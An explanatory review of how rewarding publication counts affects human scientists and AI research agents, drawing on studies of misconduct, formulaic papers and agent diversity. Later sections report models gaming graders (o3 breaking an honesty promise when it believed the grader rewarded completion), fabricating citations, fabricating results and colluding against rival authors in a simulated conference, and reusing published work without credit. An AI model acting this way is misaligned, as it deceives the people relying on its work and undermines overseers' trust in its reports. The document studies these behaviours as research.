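Part of the pattern may come from better research rather than overstated results. Productive states may have better universities, whose researchers choose better hypotheses, as in Stewart and Plotkin's model. Fanelli doubted that this explained everything, because researchers in states that spent more on research per academic did not report more positive results. But he could not rule it out, and all the factors in his model together accounted for only about 5% of the variation between papers. A state's average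 is also a crude measure of the pressure on any one scientist.

Fanelli's later work looked at individual authors and more serious problems, and mostly failed to find the link. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage, Not Gender or Pressures* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015) compared 611 retracted papers with others from the same journals. Journals usually retract papers because of misconduct. Authors who published a lot were less likely to have a paper retracted and more likely to have corrected one, which suggests they took more care over their record.

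Retractions are an imperfect guide, because a paper is retracted only if someone complains and the journal acts. For *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016), Bik, Casadevall and Fang instead inspected the images in 20,621 papers themselves and found that 3.8% used the same image to represent different experiments. Some of these were labeling mistakes, but in others someone had rotated, cut or patched the image. Among other papers by people who had written one of these, the figure was 11.1%, so the problem was concentrated among certain people or laboratories.

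Fanelli, Costas and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct via Matched-Control Analysis*, used 346 of these papers, all from the journal *PLoS ONE*, to study which authors were more likely to have duplicated images. In the main tests, authors who published more were no more likely to have done so. The risk was higher in countries that paid authors cash for papers.

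But differences between countries could hide differences between authors, so Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues (2022), in *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?*, compared each paper with two from the same country. In China and South Korea, which offered cash, the risk rose with output among early-career authors and was higher at universities with low international rankings. The lowest tier of Chinese universities paid an average of $1,661 for a paper in *PLoS ONE*, more than four times what the top tier paid. In other countries, productive authors showed no extra risk.

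Fanelli and colleagues concluded that cash may encourage misconduct but that general pressure to publish does not. The evidence about cash is thin, because 136 of the 146 papers with duplicated images from the two cash-paying countries came from China. Anything else that distinguishes Chinese research, such as training or supervision, could explain the result. The conclusion about general pressure relies on output as a sign of pressure, which is questionable. A scientist with two papers who needs five by next year may be under more pressure than one who already has 50, but would appear in the data as unproductive.

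*Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University* reports a survey of 244 Ethiopian researchers in which 38% admitted some form of misconduct. The odds of admitting it were about three times as high among those who reported pressure to publish, but the plausible range ran from almost no difference to ten times the odds. People who admit misconduct may also blame pressure to excuse it. In Norway, *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter* reports that about 1% of doctoral candidates admitted severe misconduct and about 1% admitted presenting results in a misleading way. The two surveys asked different groups about different offenses, so the gap between their results is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries.

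These four studies give reason to consider fraud separately from milder overstatement. Fraud puts a career at risk, and successful scientists have the most to lose. Leaving out a failed test or describing a weak result as strong is much less risky, so rewarding the number of papers could plausibly encourage it even without affecting fraud. Only Fanelli's 2010 study could detect such an effect on milder overstatement, and its evidence is the most indirect of the four.

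### A surge of papers from one health survey

Since about 2022, scientists judged by their publications have had tools that make papers much easier to produce. The clearest sign of trouble comes from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US government interviews and examines around 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the data and use free software to extract and analyze them.

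In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that used NHANES to link a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

A recent round of the survey contained over 700 variables, which can form about 245,000 pairs. Even if none of the variables were related, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 12,000 apparent links. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group could run all the comparisons and write up whichever ones look significant, without starting from a hypothesis. Paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to people who want to be listed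 as authors, could do this on a large scale.

Depression was the most common condition. 28 papers each linked it to a single factor, though a few of those factors were nearly the same. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as if one team had tested them all and applied a standard correction for the number of tests. Only 13 remained statistically significant. The other 15 are not necessarily false, and the correction is strict. But nobody knows how many other factors researchers tested and never wrote up. If there were hundreds, a correction for 28 tests is too lenient.

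These papers may show all three practices. Splitting a large question into single factors gives one paper for each factor. One group submitted two analyses of the same body-shape index to different journals at the same time, one on calcium deposits in an artery and one on cognitive impairment, and both were accepted. Two papers examined the same link between an inflammation index and diabetes, using different but overlapping years of data. Ten of 14 papers on that index left out some of the available years. Researchers may have good reasons to leave out years, but doing so also lets them search for the years that give the best result.

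Suchak and colleagues did not claim that any particular paper came from a paper mill, and many of the links remained significant after correction. They also inferred the use of AI from the timing and the repetitive format rather than measuring it. The timing only partly fits, because the number of papers had already grown eightfold in 2022, while OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year and journals take months to review a paper. Software for extracting the data had already been available for years. Someone probably found a type of paper that journals would accept, and chatbots may then have made it easier to copy.

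The problem extends beyond one survey. In *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) note that similar manuscripts have overwhelmed some journals. The *Journal of Global Health* introduced reporting rules for such papers in 2025. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describes similar concerns about genetic studies based on UK Biobank, a large British health database. It also raises the question of whether papers that republish extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study count as original work.

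### What happened to scientists who used AI

The NHANES papers are an extreme case, chosen because they looked formulaic. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before a journal has reviewed them, to study scientists in general. To detect AI use, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and learned how its wording differed from that of the originals. They then compared scientists' output before and after their first paper with signs of AI use, and compared it with the output of similar scientists whose papers showed no such signs.

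The scientists who adopted AI later posted 36% more papers in a repository that covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, 53% more in biology and 60% more in the social sciences. The increase was largest, at 43% to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions. It was 24% to 46% among researchers with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries. This is what one would expect if AI mainly saves time on writing in English.

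The true effect may be smaller. Scientists who are about to have a productive year may be more likely to try AI. The method also dates adoption from a paper, so it tends to place adoption when the scientist is already publishing. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that papers with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Scores from reviewers at a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The researchers concluded that elaborate language often disguises weak work. If so, it often didn't fool reviewers, who gave the more complex AI-assisted papers lower scores. The reversal means that readers can no longer treat fluent, complex prose as a sign of careful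 work. It doesn't show that AI-assisted papers were worse on average.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Most of the AI in the study was older machine learning, which finds patterns in data, rather than chatbots that write text. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. The gap remained among scientists with similar early careers, though ambition or funding could still explain some of it.

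To see what this did to science as a whole, Hao and colleagues used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a point in space, so that papers on similar topics lay close together. They took batches of papers and measured the distance from the center of each batch to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI, so they covered a slightly narrower range of topics. The narrowing was related to the amount of available data, and almost unrelated to how well funded a topic was. Scientists using AI, which needs data, moved toward topics with plenty of it, much as the researchers who wrote the NHANES papers did.

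Hao and colleagues also suspected that more scientists were unknowingly repeating one another. Among papers that cited the same earlier work, the most similar pairs that didn't cite each other were far more alike than the most similar pairs that did. But there were about ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, and a larger group would be expected to contain more extreme cases. The result is a reason to look for duplication, but it doesn't measure how much there is.

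AI can broaden research as well as narrow it. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. AlphaFold made neglected topics easier to study by supplying information that had been missing. Kusumegi and colleagues likewise found that scientists who adopted language models cited more books, as well as newer and less-cited work.

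### Easier writing or the reward for papers

A researcher with three finished studies and time to write up only one would publish more if AI sped up the writing, even if nobody counted papers. A rise in output after scientists adopt AI therefore doesn't by itself show that counting has distorted anything. In Kuhle's model, people write unread papers only because papers are counted, so the effect of rewarding output should be easiest to see in papers that few readers need.

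The NHANES papers come closest to this description. Two of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 had a main author in China, compared with 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. Researchers in many countries could use the same data and software. AI seems to help Asian researchers more, but even the largest increase that Kusumegi and colleagues found was less than a doubling, so easier writing for existing authors can't explain a rise from 2 papers to 292. Easier writing could have attracted new authors, but that wouldn't explain why so few of them worked elsewhere.

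Rewards are one possible explanation, although most of the surge came after China's ministries told institutions in 2020 to stop paying cash for papers. Hospitals and universities that still required papers for promotion could have kept up demand. A few paper mills with a profitable template could also have produced the pattern, but their customers would still need a reason to buy papers.

A better test would compare scientists who have the same AI tools but different rewards. Within one country and field, researchers could compare scientists who began using AI in the same year, some of whom still needed papers for a promotion and some of whom had already reached the highest rank. If both groups published 40% more, with no change in how much each paper contained, easier writing could explain the increase. If those who needed papers also began to publish more single-factor papers, overlapping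 reports and results that disappear when others use all the data, the reward would be the more likely cause.

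## Whether a count changes what an agent does

A count could change an agent's output through training, selection among rival systems, instructions, or an owner's choices about what to run and release. The evidence is strongest for training, because researchers have changed a model's reward and measured the result. However, those experiments dealt with coding tasks, citations and criticisms of papers. They did not test whether an agent rewarded for each paper will split its results across several papers, so they are only indirect evidence about fragmentation.

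### Rewards that leave out soundness

Suppose an agent has found ten possible results in a dataset. The first has a 95% chance of being sound, the second 85%, and so on down to 5%. If the agent reports all ten, it can expect five to be sound, so its precision is 50%. If it reports only the best three, its precision is 85%. A reward of one point per reported result is highest when the agent reports all ten. A reward for precision alone is highest when it reports only one, which leaves about four sound results unreported.

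Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, tested a similar trade-off. They trained a small language model to review machine-learning papers by listing criticisms. Precision was the share of its criticisms that rested on correct premises and raised a serious doubt about a main claim. Recall was the share of known good criticisms, collected from human and AI reviews of the same paper, that the list covered. The reward combined the two in a standard formula:

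F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Ryu and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the reward, retrained the model each time, and tested every version on 100 papers.

| Reward used in training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Precision replaced by matches with known criticisms | 22.3% | 47.5% |
| No check that premises are correct | 13.1% | 53.0% |
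| No check that the doubt is serious | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Precision only | 65.0% | 10.3% |

In the second row, a criticism counted as good if it matched a known good one. The model still covered almost as many known concerns, but its precision fell by more than half, probably because a criticism can raise the right concern and still get the facts of the paper wrong. Without any check on premises, precision fell to 13.1%, which means about one good criticism in a list of eight instead of about four. This version's recall was still slightly higher than the original's.

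A poor check did nearly as much damage. Ryu and colleagues had trained their soundness checker to imitate a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Without that training, the checker's verdicts bore almost no relation to GPT-5.4's, and the reviewer's precision fell to 20.4%.

This is good evidence that leaving soundness out of a reward makes criticisms less sound, though each version had only one training run and GPT-5.4 did the grading. It is weaker evidence about rewarding a count, because the reward was for coverage. Repeating a criticism earned no extra recall, and the test scored only the first eight criticisms. A reward for each item would have neither limit and might lower precision further.

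The reward also affected how many criticisms the model listed. It averaged 6.6 per paper before reinforcement learning and 8.9 after training with the full reward. When Ryu and colleagues instead rewarded it for writing a review that a judge preferred to a human's, with the judge told to penalize repetition and generic criticism, it averaged 5.0.

### Habits that come along with the reward

Training can also spread habits that nobody meant to reward. For each paper, Ryu and colleagues sampled six reviews, scored them, and adjusted the model towards those that scored above the group's average. None of the model's criticisms contained the words "can you" before this stage, but 72% did afterwards. These criticisms were sound more often than the rest, perhaps because a request for evidence is less likely to be wrong than an accusation. But complaints about inconsistent notation also rose from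 0.3% to 9.5% of criticisms, although they were sound less often and one proposed a correction identical to the original formula.

The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, shows how a trait can spread in this way. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more offspring. In training, the individuals are drafts, and w is how strongly the reward favors each one.

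Suppose half of an agent's drafts split a study into several papers. Each draft that splits gets a reward of 3, and each draft that keeps the study whole gets 1. If drafts become more or less common in proportion to their reward, the share that split rises by the covariance between splitting and reward (0.5) divided by the average reward (2), which is 25 percentage points, to 75%. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but in the same direction. Splitting spreads because it is correlated with acceptance, even though the developer rewarded only accepted papers.

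*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a deliberately simple test of this. A hidden quality determined the reward, and the experiment varied how closely that quality correlated with a second trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked the change closely. The trait could not spread if none of the available actions showed it. This limit offers little protection against splitting results across papers, since language models were trained on many papers by scientists who did so.

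Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. A developer who found an agent splitting its results could use such measurements to identify which part of the reward was responsible.

### Models that side with their grader

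A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that aims to do the task well, as long as the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

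| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on style, such as which quotation marks to use. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. This suggests that training made the models more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any instruction they read. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

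Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, after training had taught it to cheat on tests. Its behavior shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Learning one way to exploit a grader seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in general.

None of this involved counting papers, but it weakens the argument that owners can fix the problem by rewriting a prompt. If a reward-seeking agent believed that whoever scores its work counts papers, it might produce three for an owner who asked for one.

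The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show why o3 responded as it did.

Training on varied tasks may encourage reward-seeking. A trick for passing one kind of programming test doesn't help with a literature search, but guessing what the grader wants helps with both. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare at the start. If real training works the same way, research agents may be unusually exposed to this effect because they need a wide range of skills.

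### More citations, real or not

Citations come closer to a count of research outputs. An answer with eight references looks better supported than one with three, and a hurried evaluator won't check whether all eight exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) preregistered the hypotheses and analysis, then asked open models 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Some models had only been trained to predict text, while others had also gone through post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

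Post-trained models fabricated citations at a rate of 56.7%, compared with 4.8% for the others. In the original set of 12 models, asking for citations raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in the rest. Longer answers offer more room for mistakes, so Naboulsi also asked for answers of similar length without requesting citations. The request for citations still had the larger effect, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the preregistered one.

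Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on only the surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. The model favored the post-trained answers 86% of the time, and further analysis showed that this was mainly because those answers had more citations. An evaluator who counts references without checking them would therefore reward the models that invent the most references.

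That doesn't prove that such rewards caused the fabrication. Naboulsi changed the prompts but not the reward in training, so the experiment is better evidence about prompts than about training. A model that has only learned to follow instructions will also supply citations when someone asks for them. One registered prediction failed too. Naboulsi expected that, if rewards were responsible, post-training would raise fabrication most where inventing a source was most tempting, but the rise showed no such pattern. The measured rates may also be too high, because the language model that checked the citations sometimes failed to find real sources.

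### Choosing systems by their scores

Review scores can shape an agent's work even if the developer never trains a model on them. If the developer keeps copying the versions of the agent that an automated reviewer scores highest, the features that raised their scores will spread, much as careless methods spread among the laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model. The Price equation applies too, with versions of the agent in place of drafts.

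Some of those features will be real improvements. If the reviewer's errors are random and vary as much as the true quality of the versions, about half of the winner's lead over the average comes from quality and half from luck. The part due to luck disappears when a second reviewer scores the same version. A consistent error is more harmful, because a reviewer that overrates confident claims will favor confident versions in every round.

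Choosing between versions of an agent by their number of accepted papers adds a preference for volume. If one version writes 10 papers and 6 are accepted, while another writes 40 and 8 are accepted, the second is chosen even though its acceptance rate is 20% instead of 60%.

Developers have also used such scores as training rewards. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes CycleResearcher, a 2025 system in which one model wrote manuscripts and another, trained to imitate human reviewers' scores, provided the reward. The pressure is similar in both cases, but a habit learned in training is harder to remove than a line in a prompt.

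Results from Google's ScientistTwo hint at the effect's size. Its papers' acceptance rate was about 20 percentage points higher with the reviewer whose comments had guided its revisions than with another reviewer. Some of that gap may come from revising to suit the first reviewer's tastes, but the second reviewer may simply have been stricter. Having both reviewers score the unrevised drafts would help separate the two explanations.

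### Telling agents to get papers accepted

Naboulsi's results show that a single request in a prompt can change how much a model fabricates, without any training or selection. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a broader goal. In its simulated conference, 50 agents wrote and reviewed papers over ten rounds, and the prompt told them to maximize their own acceptances as authors. They could skip a research idea, write an honest paper on it with more or less effort, or fabricate a result. Fabricated papers looked stronger, but agents had to miss two rounds if reviewers caught them.

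Li and colleagues compared two rules for how many papers an author could submit. One allowed three per round, and the other allowed between one and five, depending on the author's average past score, so a weak paper could reduce how many the author could submit later. The table covers the simulations without alliances between agents that were run with both models. In these simulations, reviewers could also give rivals unfairly low scores.

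| Model | Limit on papers | Fabricated papers | Decisions to submit nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Fixed | 0.4% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Depends on average score | 0.4% | 16% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Fixed | 55.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Depends on average score | 54.3% | 1% |

The choice of model affected honesty far more than the rule did. With the same goal and penalties, one model almost never fabricated, while the other, Qwen, did so in more than half of its papers. That was probably too often even for an agent that cared only about acceptances. In the baseline version of the conference, simple programs that calculated the most rewarding choice fabricated 3.3% of their papers. Confusion may explain part of Qwen's behavior. Although it answered about eight of nine quiz questions about the rules correctly, at least half of its decisions called for more papers than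 its budget or limit allowed.

When a low average score could reduce its future allowance, DeepSeek was about twice as likely to submit nothing. Qwen did not respond to the rule. An incentive to protect one's average can therefore reduce an agent's output, but only if the agent takes it into account.

Li and colleagues also changed the agents' stated goal, which affected DeepSeek much more than Qwen. They placed some agents in alliances of five and let reviewers mark down papers by outsiders. DeepSeek agents told to maximize the alliance's acceptances marked down outsiders' papers in 75% of the cases where they could. When told to count only their own papers, they did so in 39%, still well above the 12% among reviewers outside the alliances. The same change in wording lowered Qwen's rate only from 30% to 26%.

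Every author in the simulation was instructed to maximize acceptances, so the simulation can't show how much of the fabrication that instruction caused. Qwen might have fabricated just as often if the prompt had asked for reliable findings. Choosing "fabricate" from a menu in a game is also different from inventing data in a real study, where nobody has listed fabrication as an option.

### What owners run and release

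An owner can change the count without changing the agent at all. If an owner starts N runs, a share f of them produce a finished paper, and the owner releases a share r of those, the count is

N × f × r

The agent's ability affects only f.

The time an owner spends reading papers often affects output more than the cost of the runs does. Suppose an owner has $10,000 to spend, each paper costs $9 to generate, and the owner spends two hours checking each one, at $50 an hour. Each paper then costs $109 in total, so the budget covers 91 papers. An owner who stops checking can produce 1,111, about twelve times as many, with no change in how the agent works.

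Choosing what to release can also cause inflation, even when the agent's work is honest. Suppose an owner has an agent test 20 unrelated false ideas, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. There is a 64% chance that at least one result will look significant. If the owner releases only the reports with significant results, readers see what looks like a discovery and never learn about the other tests. Each report may describe its own test accurately, so an audit of the published paper alone could miss the problem.

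The evidence from human scientists applies most directly to agents' owners, because the person who wants the promotion or bonus is still human. But the scientists had to write each extra paper or pay someone else for it. An agent's owner only has to start another run, so the same reward could increase output much more.

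## Whether agents split or repeat their results

An owner who starts another run gets another paper, but not necessarily a new result. Several studies have measured how often AI research agents repeat themselves, one another or the existing literature. None of them rewarded the agents for the number of outputs, so they show how much agents repeat even without that incentive. There is far less evidence on whether agents split one result across several papers.

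### How researchers measure variety

To compare thousands of ideas, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then calculate the cosine similarity of two lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common.

An average similarity doesn't say how many different ideas a collection contains. The Vendi score estimates this as an effective number of distinct items. Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. To calculate the score for n items, researchers put all the pairwise similarities in a table, divide it by n, and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. Then

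Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two hypotheses with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.64, these are 0.82 and 0.18, and the score is 1.6, so the second hypothesis adds only 0.6 of a new idea.

The Vendi score can understate variety when texts share wording but not ideas, but it agrees fairly well with human judgement. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), five experts compared the variety of research proposals, and the score matched their verdicts in 87% of cases.

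### Ten hypotheses that amount to three

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 50 materials papers and 52 biology papers. For each paper, they asked each model ten separate times for one new hypothesis that went beyond it. The table shows the average effective number of distinct hypotheses per set of ten.

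| Source of the ten hypotheses | Materials | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Using ten models instead of one added about half a hypothesis. The last row, for hypotheses about unrelated papers, shows how much variety one could expect, and even that is not close to 10. Ten hypotheses from one model had between a third and a half of that variety.

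Bisht and colleagues suspect that post-training causes the repetition. Their results are consistent with this, but they didn't test models from before that stage or compare the models with people. The prompt asked for a hypothesis that addressed a gap identified in the paper, and ten scientists given the same instructions might also have made similar suggestions. The models also couldn't see their previous answers, so an agent that kept a list of its answers might repeat itself less.

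*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, did compare agents with people. It used five agent designs and five models to generate 219,655 ideas, starting each time from five published papers. It measured variety by the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between ideas in the same research area. This was 0.554 for the agents' ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a difference of 7.5%. The agents' ideas were less varied in 11 of the 12 fields, all except mathematics. This is a much smaller problem than the Vendi scores might suggest, and some of the difference may come from the uniform style in which models write.

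The agents in all five designs had instructions to be original. Agent Laboratory's instructions were the strongest, calling for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Of the five designs, its ideas were the farthest from the papers it started with, at an average distance of 0.382, though later human papers that cited those papers were farther still, at 0.410. But its ideas were also the least varied. The designs differed in other ways, so the wording may not be the reason, but it seems that agents can move away from the literature and still produce ideas similar to one another's.

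Repetition is hard to notice when a reviewer scores ideas one at a time. Ding and colleagues point out that each of a thousand ideas may look new compared with the literature even though all of them follow a few templates. A rule that counts only original outputs would therefore let many duplicates through unless it also compared the outputs with one another.

Varied starting material helps reduce repetition. In a small pilot, *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) had AI suggest a research direction for each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI. Merging near-duplicates left 22 distinct directions. Repetition is likely to be worse when many owners give their agents the same popular dataset or paper.

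Rewarding the number of outputs probably also makes duplication worse, by encouraging later runs that add little. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) had a model generate 500 ideas on each of several topics in language processing, and software that removed near-duplicates left 138 per topic. An earlier study had used the same method to generate 4,000 ideas per topic, about 200 of which were distinct. Eight times as many ideas yielded only about 45% more distinct ones. A developer who wanted distinct ideas might stop at 500, but one rewarded for the total would have a reason to continue.

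### Repeated experiments

Agents can also repeat themselves in the experiments they choose. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which an agent edits a program, such as one that trains a small language model, then runs it and keeps the edit if a score improves. Over 500 rounds on each of four tasks, the edited lines of code stayed as varied as ever. But the researchers also grouped the edits by purpose, and the number of different kinds in use fell by 50% to 70% over those rounds. An agent might change the learning rate again and again, each time with different code.

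The cause here was a reward for a score, not for the number of outputs. The model began with a strong preference for certain edits, and the loop reinforced that preference by keeping whatever raised the score. By round 300, the improvements on the loop's own score were at least twice as large as those on separate tests, which suggests that the agent had not simply found the best kinds of edit.

He and colleagues then changed the loop to favor neglected kinds of edit and reject edits that closely resembled any of the last 200 accepted. The new loop also undid recent changes if the separate tests showed too little improvement. Together, these measures prevented 69% of the loss of variety while slowing progress on the score very little, if at all. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of repetition if they have a reason to.

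Adding agents to a group added little variety to the research proposals in a study by Chen and colleagues. Each group discussed a topic and agreed on a proposal, with 50 separate discussions for each of 20 topics. As the groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct proposals, rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47.

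The roles that agents played made more difference. In another comparison, groups of agents playing early-career researchers with no leader scored 8.1, while groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.7. The experts' proposals were rated slightly better, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9. Agents playing senior researchers produced varied proposals when all of them had equal status, so Chen and colleagues blame the experts' low score on the combination of expertise and hierarchy rather than on expertise itself.

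### Evidence that agents' methods can vary

The clearest evidence that agents don't all do the same thing comes from data analysis. In an earlier study, 73 teams of social scientists used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex this task 20 times each, and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

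| | Statistical models run | Typical overlap between two models' choices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 342 | about 45% |
| 20 Claude Code runs | 1,058 | about 45% |
| 20 Codex runs | 359 | 70% |

The overlap between two statistical models is the number of choices they share, divided by the number that appear in either. By this measure, Claude Code's models differed from one another as much as the human teams' did, and Claude Code ran three times as many. Codex ran as many models as the human teams, but its models were more alike. Alizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that Codex also matched human variety is therefore true only of the number of models.

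Exact duplicates were about as common among the agents' models as among the human ones. In each group, between a quarter and just over a third of the models had a duplicate. But the largest set of identical human models contained three, while the agents' largest sets contained 17 and 18. Most of the agents' duplicates came from repeated checks of a preferred analysis. Both agents also rarely used data from all the available countries.

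The prompt gave every run the same question, so this study can't show whether agents choose similar questions or how much their methods vary when they choose the question themselves. In Zurich, where agents chose their own questions, most of the AI papers relied on a single method.

### Results that somebody had already published

An agent may repeat the literature without citing it, and readers may not notice unless they look for the source. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written documents (40 research proposals and ten papers by the 2024 version of The AI Scientist). The experts judged that 18 documents had either copied a published method or taken much of their method from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the cases, or 24% of all the documents. In the other six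 cases, Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors.

In the earlier study that generated 4,000 ideas per topic, experts who were not looking for copied ideas rated AI proposals as more original than human ones. That study published four of its proposals as examples, and two were among the 12 confirmed cases. Automated checks did not help much either, since the software that compared new proposals with published papers rejected only about 1% of the proposals.

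Nobody examined human proposals in the same way, so the 24% doesn't show that AI copies more than people do. The proposals also came from 2024 models and all concerned language processing. But the system that produced them was designed to generate original ideas and had no reward for quantity, so agents can reuse published work even when their developers try to prevent it.

Mathematics offers a more exact test, because experts can compare a solution with earlier ones. Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind gave its research agent, Aletheia, the 700 problems still marked as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own checker passed 212 of the agent's answers, and that people were able to grade 200 of those.

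| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Graded answers | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős intended | 13 |
| New solutions, including partial ones | 5 |
| New and complete solutions | 2 |

Fifty of the 63 correct answers were mathematically valid but meaningless, because they relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. For five of the other 13, Aletheia found a solution already in print, which is useful as long as nobody presents it as a discovery. Aletheia worked out the remaining eight itself, but people later found three of them in the literature. One problem was a variant of a question from China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a remark in a 1981 paper had answered another.

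The team found no sign in Aletheia's records that it had copied the three solutions directly from their sources. It may still have absorbed them in training, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". A proof assistant can't detect this, because a repeated proof is still valid. Searching the literature and working out what each problem meant took the team longer than any other step. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as that work continued, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) later credited the study with four.

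*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia only found in print and some of the 700 problems were not really open. The share of rediscoveries may also be unusually high. Feng and colleagues believe that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and newer models have since solved famous problems, where an earlier solution would be much harder to overlook. But a tally that credits every open problem equally makes obscure ones attractive, because they take less work to solve.

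Better agents may also repeat more of what others are doing. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of six agents the main questions of three recent machine-learning papers, but not the results or web access. The agents rediscovered 62.7% of the papers' findings on average, while OpenAI's Codex found 15.4%. The models may have seen some of the papers in training, but in two further tests without a reference paper, some of the agents' findings closely matched work that human researchers published after the models' training data ended.

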